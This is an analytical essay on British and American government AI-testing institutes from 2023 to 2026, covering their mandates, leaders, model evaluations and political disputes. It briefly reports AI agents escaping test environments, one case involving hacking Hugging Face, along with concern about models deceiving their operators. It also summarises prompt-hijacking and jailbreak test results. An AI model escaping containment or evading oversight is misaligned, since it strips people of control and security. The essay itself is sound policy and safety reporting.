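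The arrangement faltered in September 2026. AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* cited a Financial Times report that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute. Ed Davey, the Liberal Democrat leader, asked the prime minister about it in the House of Commons. Late that month, Politico reported that the White House had asked the leading companies to keep new models from the British testers until American agencies had finished their own reviews. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that access resumed after 17 days.

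Developers often hand over a model for testing only shortly before they launch it, so a seventeen-day delay, though short for a diplomatic dispute, could mean that the British results arrive after the model is public.

More worryingly, the request came from a foreign government, which had no authority over the institute but interrupted its work by speaking to the companies. Even a developer that was happy with the institute would have found that request hard to refuse. People who feared for the institute's independence had mostly imagined a developer punishing it for a harsh finding, or a British minister putting pressure on it.

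British politicians had already begun to doubt the voluntary approach. In July 2026 several OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models and data. In a September letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), Chi Onwurah, the chair of the Commons science committee, asked the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, what rules required companies to report such incidents. She also asked whether voluntary commitments were still enough or the government was considering legal requirements. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, published by PoliticsHome, asked whether the institute was still fit for purpose. She credited it with keeping Britain in touch with the United States and China as they build more powerful agents, but thought it was treading a "delicate path" as calls for regulation grew.

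Cavanaugh and Camilleri think the institute should rely less on early access and make itself useful in other ways. They want it to support Britain's AI assurance industry, the firms that check AI systems for paying customers. Other national institutes and independent evaluators already use Inspect, the institute's free testing software, and it could become the standard tool. The institute could also set the requirements for firms that test AI in critical national infrastructure, and the country's accreditation service could certify those firms. They also propose research on neglected technical problems, such as how to verify what AI developers are doing and how to trace an AI agent's actions back to whoever is responsible. They suggest a partnership with ARIA, the government's agency for high-risk research, for this work.

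The research proposal is the stronger of the two. Countries that signed an agreement to limit AI would need ways to check that others were complying, and a government laboratory outside the two AI superpowers might be a more trusted place to develop them. The partnership is complicated, however, because ARIA's chair, Matt Clifford, has taken a senior lobbying role at Anthropic while keeping his public post. Onwurah called this "a clear conflict of interest" in the same letter. The institute already relies on Anthropic's goodwill, so it might want a partner with weaker ties to the company.

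The assurance proposal has a bigger drawback. The two authors cite government estimates that the British assurance industry could be worth nearly £20 billion a year by 2030, and they acknowledge that the institute would need a wider mandate to help build it. The institute's testing expertise would suit it to setting technical requirements, but helping British firms win contracts would give it a reason to avoid findings that make those firms look bad. It would also make the institute more like the American center, which combines testing with promotion.

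Neither proposal replaces early access. Without it, the institute could still test open models, which requires no permission, and closed models once they are on sale. But by its own comparison, open models are four to seven months behind closed ones at hacking, and any warning after a launch comes too late to prevent the first misuse. Without the developers' help, the institute would also lose access to versions with the safeguards removed. It could still inform the public and help people defend themselves, but it would be much less able to get a developer to fix a problem before release.

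### A change of leaders and a letter to the prime minister

Jade Leung also stepped down as the institute's chief technology officer that September. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced that she would leave that job and her other full-time role, as the prime minister's adviser on AI, at the end of the month for personal reasons. She would become the institute's vice-chair and security adviser to the AI Taskforce (a newer body than the 2023 taskforce that became the institute), and take a part-time fellowship at Stanford University's Hoover Institution.

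Leung's old jobs combined testing AI with promoting it, which the government had kept apart in 2023. Narayan thanked her both for building the institute and for establishing AI Growth Zones across the country. Her dual role probably made Downing Street more likely to listen to the testers, but it also meant that one of the people in charge of finding faults in AI was helping to plan its expansion. Her new roles both concern security, so the change may reduce that conflict, but the institute has lost her full-time technical leadership.

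Two months later, the institute's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, wrote to Andy Burnham, who had become prime minister in July. The four-page *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026), dated 29 November, is the institute's most prominent statement so far about loss of control. Burnham read parts of it to a committee of MPs the next day. Byrne (2026) published the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*.

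The directors wrote that AI companies now use AI to build their next models, and that there is evidence this is speeding up development. They called it highly uncertain how far this would go and whether AI could eventually build more capable AI without human involvement, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. Their main conclusion was that, unless something changes, AI systems "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". They said they believed this but remained highly uncertain. They also said that today's safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that no reliable evidence shows these techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems, as The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reported.

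This is a careful warning, and Burnham's own language was stronger. The Straits Times attributed to the letter the claim that recursive self-improvement "has come a lot closer in recent months", but the transcript shows that Burnham said this himself after he had finished quoting. The "dangerous tipping point" in his press statement was also his phrase. The distinction matters because the institute's authority rests on its evidence, and people who later find the prime minister's claims exaggerated may blame the scientists.

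The letter arrived the day before an announcement that Burnham had clearly been preparing, since he told the committee that he had taken considerable advice and had already spoken to AI companies. He may have wanted expert support for a decision he had already made. Even so, the institute's directors warned the prime minister about loss of control, and he had their warning published within a day.

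Burnham responded with four principles for an international agreement, which he hopes to reach while Britain chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027:

- People must be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in.
- Developers should disclose risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts should check how developers manage those risks, perhaps from inside the companies.
- AI should serve the public good and stay out of the hands of bad actors.

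He also gave the institute more to do. It must publish details of proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami, and it now offers its expertise to other countries and to companies that want an independent evaluation. Writing standards is a natural extension of testing, but it will take up the time of a fairly small technical staff, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri had warned only two weeks earlier against overstretching them.

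Liam Byrne, the MP who had raised the subject, asked whether the companies would go along with the principles. He said Anthropic had recently redacted much of an evaluator's published evidence about how the company uses AI to keep AI safe. Burnham replied that he had been speaking to the leading companies directly, and that some people in the industry wanted governments to intervene. His office said he had asked the companies, which remain free to decline, to be "transparent and responsible".

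## The American institute from its founding to its first renaming

The American institute had far less money than the British one, but it began alongside a legal duty on AI developers to report to the government, which Britain never had. That duty came from the White House's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), an executive order that President Joe Biden signed on 30 October 2023. Companies building the most powerful models had to disclose their training plans, how they protected the finished model from theft, and the results of their red-team tests, in which testers attack a system to find its flaws. Until officials set a better threshold, the duty covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or more than 10²³ if it was trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA.

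The order also described a dangerous model as one that might help non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, automate powerful cyberattacks, or permit the "evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation". The companies' first reports had to cover tests of whether a model could copy itself. American policy therefore treated loss of control as a danger before the institute opened.

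The reports went to the Commerce Department, NIST's parent. NIST's job was to write guidelines for safe development, work out how companies should red-team their models, and create benchmarks for harmful capabilities. During the Bletchley summit, the Department of Commerce (2023) announced a new institute within NIST to support these tasks. The institute would also develop standards for authenticating AI-generated content and give researchers places to test models.

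The Commerce Department had set up the institute by announcement, so the institute could continue after the order ended, and a later commerce secretary could change its purpose with another announcement.

### What the institute did in 2024

In February 2024 the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, chose Elizabeth Kelly as director and Elham Tabassi as chief technology officer, according to NIST's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership*. That May the institute published a strategic vision. According to the Department of Commerce, it was based on two principles: beneficial AI depends on safety, and safety depends on science. "Safety fosters innovation," Raimondo said at its release. She also wanted societies that respect human rights to write the international rules for AI. So the institute's first leaders were already presenting it as good for business and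 as a way to shape other countries' rules.

Much of the early work went through a consortium of outside organizations. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium (AISIC)* records that more than 600 applied and that membership grew from about 200 in February 2024 to more than 280. Members signed research agreements with NIST and contributed to subjects including red-teaming, content authentication and the skills AI workers need. This gave an institute of about a dozen people a lot of outside help in writing guidelines. The consortium was less useful for testing unreleased models, which developers were unlikely to share with 280 organizations.

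The institute needed agreements with the developers to do this, and it announced the first two, with OpenAI and Anthropic, on 29 August 2024. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the institute would receive major new models before and after their release and would study with each company how to measure and reduce the risks. It also planned to suggest safety improvements together with the British institute.

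The fullest account of the institute's job came two months later, in the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Biden told the institute to try to test at least two frontier models before release within 180 days, if companies cooperated. The tests had to measure four abilities:

- helping with cyberattacks
- speeding up the development of biological or chemical weapons
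- carrying out malicious behavior autonomously
- automating the development of other models that could do these things

The last ability is close to the recursive self-improvement that the British institute's directors warned about two years later.

The memorandum also covered everyday harms. The institute's guidance had to address the use of models to harass or impersonate people, and its tests could examine privacy, discrimination and freedom of expression. If it found that a model could seriously harm the public, it would give the developer the government's findings and recommendations. It had to report to the president at least once a year on its findings, whether developers had needed to fix anything, and how good its methods were. Biden left nuclear risks to the Energy Department.

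On 20 November 2024 the institute set up a taskforce, Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS), to bring in expertise it lacked. The institute chaired the group, and NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists other members from the Defense Department, the National Security Agency, the Energy Department and ten of its laboratories, the Department of Homeland Security, and the National Institutes of Health. They planned to develop tests together and run joint red-team exercises on risks ranging from nuclear weapons to attacks on critical infrastructure. Security agencies were therefore closely involved in the institute's work before Donald Trump returned to office.

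### January to June 2025

Trump rescinded Biden's executive order on his first day back as president, The Hill reported. This removed the basis for compulsory reporting but did not abolish the institute, as Meyer (2025) pointed out in *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration's reported targeting of standards agency*.

Kelly left on 5 February, a few days before the Paris summit. Insurance Journal (2025) noted that her departure left the institute's direction under Trump unclear. Two weeks later, Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reported that all of NIST's probationary employees, who are mostly recent hires with little job protection, expected to lose their jobs. The institute was bound to have many such employees because it was barely a year old, and Axios described it as "gutted". Meyer reported that up to 500 of NIST's roughly 3,400 staff were at risk and thought the institute was "effectively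 done for". The Hill reported that some staff had already received verbal notice, although officials had not decided how many people to dismiss.

The cuts were much smaller than predicted in February. Axios (2025) reported that NIST dismissed 73 probationary employees on 3 March. Of these, 42 worked in the offices that carry out the CHIPS Act, a law that subsidizes American chipmaking, and none were technical staff, so the predictions were wrong about the testers, at least in that round. But for the next three months the institute had neither its founding director nor the order behind it, and anyone thinking of joining had good reason to hesitate.

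### Howard Lutnick's statement

On 3 June 2025 Trump's commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The Department of Commerce's announcement, *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), begins with the economic and security benefits of AI. In it, the department promises to use its expertise to understand American and foreign AI systems and find their vulnerabilities.

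Lutnick then complained that people had used "censorship and regulations" under the "guise of national security", and promised that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards". This is a strange description of an institute that had never regulated anyone. Its guidelines were voluntary, and the one binding rule connected with its work had ended in January. Lutnick gave no example of censorship. He may have meant tests for bias, which Biden's memorandum allowed, but it also listed freedom of expression among the rights that testing should protect.

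Lutnick also wrote that the center would "evaluate and enhance U.S. innovation" while keeping systems secure, which added promotion to its testing role. He made the center industry's "primary point of contact" in government, a phrase that came almost unchanged from Biden's 2024 memorandum. Under the memorandum, the purpose of that contact was to test models for safety, security and trustworthiness, whereas Lutnick wanted testing and research that would help with "harnessing and securing the potential of commercial AI systems".

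The rest of the statement is mostly a list of six tasks. The table sets them beside the institute's earlier work.

| Task in June 2025 | What the institute had before |
|---|---|
| Write security guidelines and help industry develop voluntary standards | The same work, with safety and trustworthiness included |
| Make voluntary agreements and test for demonstrable cyber, biological and chemical risks | Agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic; tests for the same three risks and for system autonomy |
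| Compare American and adversary AI, and track the use of foreign AI and the state of competition | No equivalent |
| Look for vulnerabilities, foreign influence and backdoors in adversaries' AI | No equivalent |
| Coordinate testing with defense, energy, homeland security and intelligence agencies | The TRAINS taskforce |
| Resist "burdensome" foreign regulation and ensure American dominance of AI standards | Cooperation with allied countries' institutes |

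Three of the six tasks continued existing work, at least in outline. On international standards, Raimondo had wanted like-minded countries to set the rules together. Lutnick went further, but both thought standards were worth competing over. The instruction to resist foreign regulation was a bigger change, because neither the 2023 announcement nor the 2024 memorandum had asked the institute to argue against other countries' laws. A scientific body has no obvious need to do so.

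The center would stay inside NIST and work with other parts of the Commerce Department, including the Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls.

Lutnick's statement does not mention loss of control. Biden's memorandum had listed cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical weapons and system autonomy, followed by "other risks as appropriate". Lutnick's statement lists only the first three, in the same order, so it was probably based on the older list, with autonomy left out deliberately.

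Lutnick introduced his list with "such as", which leaves room for other tests, so the center's staff could still study autonomy without defying him. He came closest to the subject when he asked for checks on "covert, malicious behavior", but only in adversaries' systems. That task would not cover an American model that learned in training to deceive its operators. The statement also contains nothing like the yearly report to the president, which would have required someone to put in writing whether the tests were good enough.

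### What the AI Action Plan added

In July 2025 Trump published his administration's AI strategy, America's AI Action Plan. The plan directed the center to study frontier models from China and publish evaluations of them, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. The center also had to assess American and adversary capabilities, the spread of foreign AI, international competition, and the security risks of adversaries' systems. These tasks closely follow Lutnick's statement, so the plan mainly gave them the president's backing.

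The plan also called for the center to collaborate with leading American developers, according to NIST's list of announcements. It named the center as a partner in a research program, led by the defense research agency DARPA, on interpretability (understanding how models work inside), control and robustness. This is the best evidence that American policy still addressed loss of control. But the center only supported the program, whereas Biden had told the institute to run its own tests for autonomous behavior.

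The duty to publish is a gain for the public, since Biden's memorandum had sent the institute's findings to the White House, other agencies and the developers. But NIST mentions the duty only for Chinese models, so whether the center published a bad result for an American company depended more on officials' judgment and the company's continued goodwill.

### The first DeepSeek evaluation

On 30 September 2025, the center released its first big evaluation under the new name, of models from DeepSeek, whose R1 had become popular that January. Staff compared R1, an updated version called R1-0528, and the newer V3.1 with four American models: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. They used 19 benchmarks, some public and others that the center had built with universities and federal agencies. Ticong (2025) reports in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals,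 Warn Researchers* that staff downloaded DeepSeek's weights and ran the models themselves instead of using the company's service.

The best American model beat V3.1 on almost every capability benchmark. The gap was widest in software engineering and hacking, where the American model solved over 20% more tasks. This was useful to know because many people were wondering whether China had caught up.

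The finding on cost is weaker. NIST claimed in a heading that DeepSeek's models cost more than "comparable U.S. models", but its evidence was that only one American model cost less, by 35% on average for similar performance across 13 benchmarks. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identified that model as GPT-5-mini, the small version of OpenAI's flagship. A comparison with a more expensive American model might have favored DeepSeek. In April 2026, the center found that a newer DeepSeek model was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, according to NIST.

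The center also tested how vulnerable AI agents are to hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent will read, such as an email, so that the agent follows them instead of its user's. Agents running on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as agents running on the leading American models. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole passwords. NIST's summary gives only the ratio, however, which would be much less alarming if the American models' rate was very small.

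The jailbreaking result needs no such caution, because NIST published both rates. Under a common jailbreaking technique, R1-0528 answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. The center ran the weights directly, without any filters DeepSeek adds to its own service, so the test is a good guide to what a criminal could do with the downloaded model, though not to how the company's app would respond. Of all the published results, this one bears most directly on catastrophic risk, but a model's knowledge limits the harm it can do, and the center had just found DeepSeek's models less capable.

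Finally, the center tested the models on 190 politically sensitive questions. DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*. The center later used much the same method on another Chinese model, Kimi K2 Thinking, and compared several models by their "CCP alignment score", according to NIST. This work has little to do with mass death or loss of control, though propaganda in a widely used product is a fair subject for a government to study. It is also an odd priority for an institute whose new secretary had just complained about censorship. A few months earlier, British ministers had promised that their own testers would stay out of questions about free speech.

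Lutnick used the results to promote American AI. He said, "The report is clear that American AI dominates," and called reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". Darin LaHood, a Republican congressman, told Axios he hoped the report would win more support for a bill to ban DeepSeek from government devices.

Eric Hartford, a software developer, called the evaluation a "political hit piece disguised as science". He objected that it contained no evidence of backdoors, spyware or stolen data, and thought the government was trying to protect American companies from open competition. He was right that the center's main findings do not include a backdoor, which matters because Lutnick's June statement had specifically raised that possibility. Running the model locally also would not reveal what DeepSeek's own service does with its customers' data. But Hartford's conclusion goes too far.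 He could have rejected Lutnick's sales pitch and still accepted the center's measurements, because an agent that obeys a stranger's hidden instructions is a security problem whatever the evaluators' motives.

### A new name or a new purpose?

Some of the evidence suggests that little changed apart from the name. In *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute*, the government technology news site Nextgov expected the center to keep writing guidance and testing models after June 2025. The agent hijacking tests also continued. Before the renaming, the institute had tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet for hijacking, using software from researchers at ETH Zurich that simulates everyday jobs in an office, a bank, a travel service and the messaging app Slack. NIST now credits that work to CAISI, and the DeepSeek evaluation applied the same kind of test to a Chinese competitor. The TRAINS taskforce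 also survived, and by May 2026 it had participants from more than ten agencies.

Paulo Carvao (2025), writing at the Harvard Kennedy School, saw a much deeper change, describing the renaming as a turn from "long-term risk mitigation and public accountability" toward innovation, speed and global competition. He slightly overstates the contrast, since Biden's memorandum had also warned about losing ground to competitors, and Raimondo's department had promoted American leadership when it launched TRAINS. These ambitions were reasons for testing models in 2024, but pursuing them became part of the institute's job in 2025.

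Carvao is closer to the truth about the center's purpose, though those who expected continuity were largely right about its tests for misuse. The most serious loss for work on catastrophic risk was the removal of system autonomy from the list of risks. The institute was supposed to test whether models could act maliciously on their own, but it now had no explicit instruction to do so, at a time when developers were giving their models more freedom to act. NIST kept the same list under the center's third name, so the omission was not a one-off.

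The promotional role also makes the center's findings harder to trust, even when the science is good. If the center found that a new Chinese model could help a beginner make a pathogen, foreign governments could dismiss the warning as advertising, because they have already seen the center's own secretary use one of its reports that way. If the center publishes nothing about an American model, they will not know whether the model passed its tests or the center was protecting a customer.

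## The American center in 2026: wider testing, lost directors and a third name

CAISI began 2026 with testing agreements with two developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, and had agreements with five by May. It lost two directors between April and July. In June, White House officials told it to stop publishing its assessments of models, according to press reports.

The center's early projects in 2026 were modest. NIST lists a research agreement with OpenMined, a nonprofit, and another with the General Services Administration, the federal government's purchasing agency, to help evaluate AI systems that agencies might buy. In April the center tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, the newest model from a company it had studied since 2025.

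### Collin Burns's few days in charge

That month the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns to run the center, but he lost the job within days. Burns had been a researcher at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, two of the companies whose models he would have been testing.

*Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reported the department's explanation in the Daily Signal, a conservative news site. Burns was still going through onboarding when the department picked Chris Fall instead. Fall had directed the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. An official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and said the department had decided to move in a different direction.

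Other reporters wrote that Burns was fired. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, the White House removed him four days into the job, partly out of hostility to Anthropic. Straight Arrow's *Third AI leader out in a year* also blamed his ties to the company. Anthropic had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its models, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had responded by declaring it a supply chain risk.

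The two accounts disagree about whether Burns had taken up the post, and the department never gave a reason for his exit. His last employer was known when the department chose him, so the most likely explanation is that someone more senior objected afterwards. The episode could discourage other people at the leading developers from taking such posts, even though they are among the best qualified to test frontier models.

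### Agreements with five developers

On 5 May the center announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that would let it test their models before release. Its older agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic continued, but the parties had renegotiated them to fit commerce secretary Howard Lutnick's instructions and the AI Action Plan. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called the announcement a sharp change for a White House that had put rapid innovation ahead of guardrails.

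Anthropic's Mythos Preview was a major reason for the change. The company announced the model in April and at first gave it to only about 40 organizations, because it was so good at hacking. By early May the administration was reportedly considering whether to review new models before release.

Until the three new agreements, the center had no agreed way to look for dangerous abilities in Google's or xAI's models before they reached the public. Later in May, the Commerce Department took down the part of its website describing the agreements and gave no reason, Transformer reported. Two people familiar with the center said testing went on as before, so the deletion probably affected only what outsiders could check.

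### The executive order of 2 June

A month after the agreements, Trump signed an executive order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026), which set up a second system for testing frontier models. He put three other parts of the government in charge of it: the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA), and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian computer networks.

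They had 60 days to create a secret set of benchmarks for AI models' hacking abilities and design a voluntary arrangement with developers. The NSA's director would use the benchmarks to decide which models counted as "covered frontier models". Under the arrangement, a developer could ask whether its model met that definition, help choose the other trusted partners who would receive the model, and let the government examine it for up to 30 days before they did. An earlier draft reportedly allowed 90 days. Trump ruled out using this part of the order to create any compulsory license or approval.

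The order does not name CAISI, and the three lead agencies may run the process without it, though they must consult the commerce secretary, acting through the director of NIST. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* cited a Wall Street Journal report that some officials thought Trump was giving a new group work that the center already did.

Involving the NSA made sense because it knows more about hacking than a standards agency does, and because secret benchmarks are harder for a developer to train a model to pass. However, the benchmarks cover only cyber capabilities, so a model that was mediocre at hacking might fall below the threshold even if it could guide a beginner through making a pathogen or was unusually good at deceiving its operators. The center's own remit at least includes biology.

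### Export controls on Anthropic

Ten days later the government forced two American models off the market. It used export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreign countries and foreign nationals. Officials had used these controls mainly on computer chips. Lawfare, a site that covers national security law, described this as the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

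Anthropic had just released Fable 5, a public model with extra guardrails, alongside the more restricted Mythos 5. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, to warn that people could jailbreak the models. Researchers at Amazon, an Anthropic partner and investor, had found a way around Fable's safeguards, according to MLex's *Anthropic says US government lifts export controls on Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026).

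The next day Lutnick, on Trump's instructions, sent Anthropic a letter barring foreign nationals from using either model. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) explained that the ban extended to foreign employees of American companies. Anthropic responded by suspending both models for everyone. When its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Lutnick that the order would have this effect, Lutnick said that was the goal.

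On 26 June the government let a list of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again. In a letter quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*, Lutnick wrote that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for these partners. He lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and the models began to return the next day.

The administration and Anthropic still disagree about who was at fault. In Axios' *They screwed us*, an administration official said Anthropic knew that a jailbreak was possible and released the models anyway. Anthropic said the government had explicitly approved Fable's release. Cybersecurity experts later wrote to the administration that other leading models had the same weakness. Their objection is persuasive. The British institute has found weaknesses in the safeguards of every system it has tested, so a rule against any model that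 someone can jailbreak would leave very few on sale.

CAISI seems to have had little to do with the decision to block the models, which emerged from a struggle among officials close to the president. Transformer described the center as only "peripherally involved". Fall reportedly received a briefing on what the model could do, and his staff appear to have tested it days before it went offline, but the tests had little effect on the decision. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the block arbitrary because it was based on no formal testing process or agreed threshold for danger.

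The center had more influence on the models' return. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* reported that Anthropic sent engineers to Washington to show that it had dealt with the problem, and that Fall held technical meetings there. Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) cites a US official who said that the center and the NSA judged Anthropic's first changes inadequate and that the company then made more. The official had an interest in making a chaotic three weeks look like a careful review, but the account fits the other evidence. Politicians decided to block the models, and the center then helped decide whether Anthropic's changes were adequate.

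The episode also changed what "voluntary" means for American developers. The center still can't compel companies to cooperate, but Lutnick, who oversees it, has shown he can remove a company's best products from the market overnight. At the time, OpenAI was holding back GPT-5.6 and discussing its release with officials every day. In August the administration completed the voluntary framework required by the June order, and the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, called it licensing that was "voluntary" in name only. Such pressure could make companies more willing to cooperate with testers. But a government that can act without published thresholds could also use this power in a political dispute, and it was already in one with Anthropic.

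### Two assessments of Chinese models

In July the center published assessments of two Chinese open-weight models. The first, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), came out on 17 July, according to NIST. Staff downloaded the model and ran it on their own servers. They first reproduced two of the developer's published scores to check that they had set it up correctly.

They concluded that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out in June. It performed about as well overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released six months earlier, and about as well at hacking as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. Z.ai had claimed that the model's coding ability was between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. The center tested part of that claim with a private benchmark, in which models rewrite software tools in a different programming language. GLM-5.2 scored 42%,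 compared with 61% for Opus 4.8 and 80% for Mythos Preview. The gap was smaller on a well-known public benchmark, where developers have more opportunity to train on the questions.

The results on misuse were mixed. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even with known jailbreaks. But it refused none of the ten tasks in which testers asked for working attacks on real browser flaws without saying they meant harm. The safeguards therefore seem to depend more on how a request is worded than on what it asks for. The model also answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models did. The center did not check whether those answers were accurate, so the result shows that the safeguards are weak but not that the model could help anyone make a weapon.

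GLM-5.2 resisted agent hijacking well, whereas DeepSeek had done badly in 2025. None of the 31 publicly known attacks that the center tried succeeded, although automated attacks tailored to the model beat it more easily than they beat the closed American models. These results are some of the most useful evidence of the center's impartiality, because an agency that wanted only to make Chinese AI look dangerous would have had little reason to publish them.

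The second assessment, released on 23 July, was a joint project with the British institute. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers only hacking, and its main finding is that Moonshot AI's new model was well behind the leading American ones. The testers gave the models 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser. The best models ran code of their own choosing, the most serious outcome, in 20 of the 41 cases on average, while Kimi K3 did so in none.

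The institutes also used the simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network that the British had given to Mythos Preview in April.

| Model | Average step reached, out of 32 |
|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 11 |
| Kimi K3 | 17 |
| Best American models | 28.5 |

The most worrying result, which these averages hide, is that Kimi K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, and its safeguards did nothing to stop it. Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete the attack only about three months earlier, and Moonshot was about to release Kimi K3 for anyone to download. The institutes limited their conclusion to small and weakly defended systems, but criminals attack many systems of that kind.

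### Chris Fall's resignation and questions from Congress

Fall resigned on 20 July, between the two releases, after three months as director. A Commerce official told Axios that his appointment had always been temporary. In its April statement, the department had called him "the next Director" and praised the leadership he would bring, without indicating that the appointment was temporary. Arvind Raman, who had been NIST's director for three weeks, also became acting head of the center. The department expected to name a permanent director within weeks, but the post was still vacant in early November.

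By then, members of both parties were asking why the center had stopped reporting publicly. On 9 June the Wall Street Journal had reported that officials, including the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, had told the center to pause its public reports on models while the administration carried out the June order. The center would keep testing models and sharing its results within government. Officials were reportedly growing more worried at the time that models such as Mythos could help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons.

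That is a reasonable argument for withholding details that could help an attacker, such as precisely how a model breaks into a network. It only weakly supports withholding everything, since the British institute had published its main findings on Mythos Preview in April without giving instructions for an attack.

Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, asked Cairncross and the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, to let the center publish again. In his letter, he argued that published findings help other researchers and warn American businesses about unsafe Chinese models (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The second argument was likely to appeal to an administration that wanted American AI to dominate.

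On 13 August Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee that studies competition with the Chinese Communist Party, sent Lutnick a sharper letter, which the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats (2026) published. He complained that the center had no permanent leader and had stopped reporting on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. He asked Lutnick to:

- justify the departures of Burns and Fall, the deleted web page and the block on assessments
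- explain how the department would prevent incidents involving models like Kimi K3, which according to a security researcher had escaped a test environment and reached the open internet
- say how it would manage the risks of Chinese open-weight models without a permanent director at the center
- say whether the center would test future Chinese models for propaganda

Khanna was right about propaganda, since the 2025 DeepSeek evaluation tested for it and the assessment of GLM-5.2 has no section on it. The AI Action Plan told the center to study propaganda and to publish "as appropriate", so officials had some discretion. The omission matters little for catastrophic risk and arguably left more time for hacking and biology. Khanna's complaint about blocked assessments is more important, because those assessments could include tests of dangerous capabilities in American models.

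He asked Lutnick for answers by 1 September. Lutnick may have replied privately, but the administration has explained little in public. When the Journal asked about the June instruction, White House spokeswoman Liz Huston said only that Trump's AI agenda was a "whole-of-government effort" involving many agencies.

### From CAISI to CAISSI

The center's third name began with the president's dislike of the word "artificial". Trump had complained about it in July 2025, when he launched the AI Action Plan. On 22 September 2026 he told the United Nations that American documents would now use "Super Intelligence", or SI. A week later he signed an order telling federal agencies to use the new term and not to acknowledge the old one, as recounted by Hendrix (2026), in *Does the Trump Administration's Campaign to Rebrand AI as 'Super Intelligence' Matter?*

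CAISI then became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The NSA's AI unit was likewise renamed the Super Intelligence Security Center, so the change was not aimed at the testers. Trump's order doesn't explain all of the new wording. Besides replacing "AI" with "SI", officials put innovation ahead of standards and added the word "advancing", perhaps to keep the abbreviation close to the old one. NIST still gives the center the six tasks that Lutnick set in 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI".

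The new term could mislead people about the center's work. Researchers usually use "superintelligence" for a system far more capable than people, and many of them consider such a system the most serious source of catastrophic risk. The center's name now suggests that it specializes in these systems, but federal documents use the term for ordinary AI too.

### The White House link and a $10 million budget

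On 8 November the Associated Press reported that the administration had recently asked the center's officials to report informally to a White House office. The story, which ran as ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), relied on two anonymous former officials. The White House did not answer specific questions about the center and instead pointed to Trump's Super Intelligence Force. Trump had announced that body in October after meeting the heads of the largest AI companies, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026).

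Some critics fear the White House could change or suppress findings that the technology industry dislikes. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a research and advocacy group, said she hoped for "nonpartisan or bipartisan technocratic experts" in such a powerful institution. Others think being close to the president could bring the center more attention and perhaps more money.

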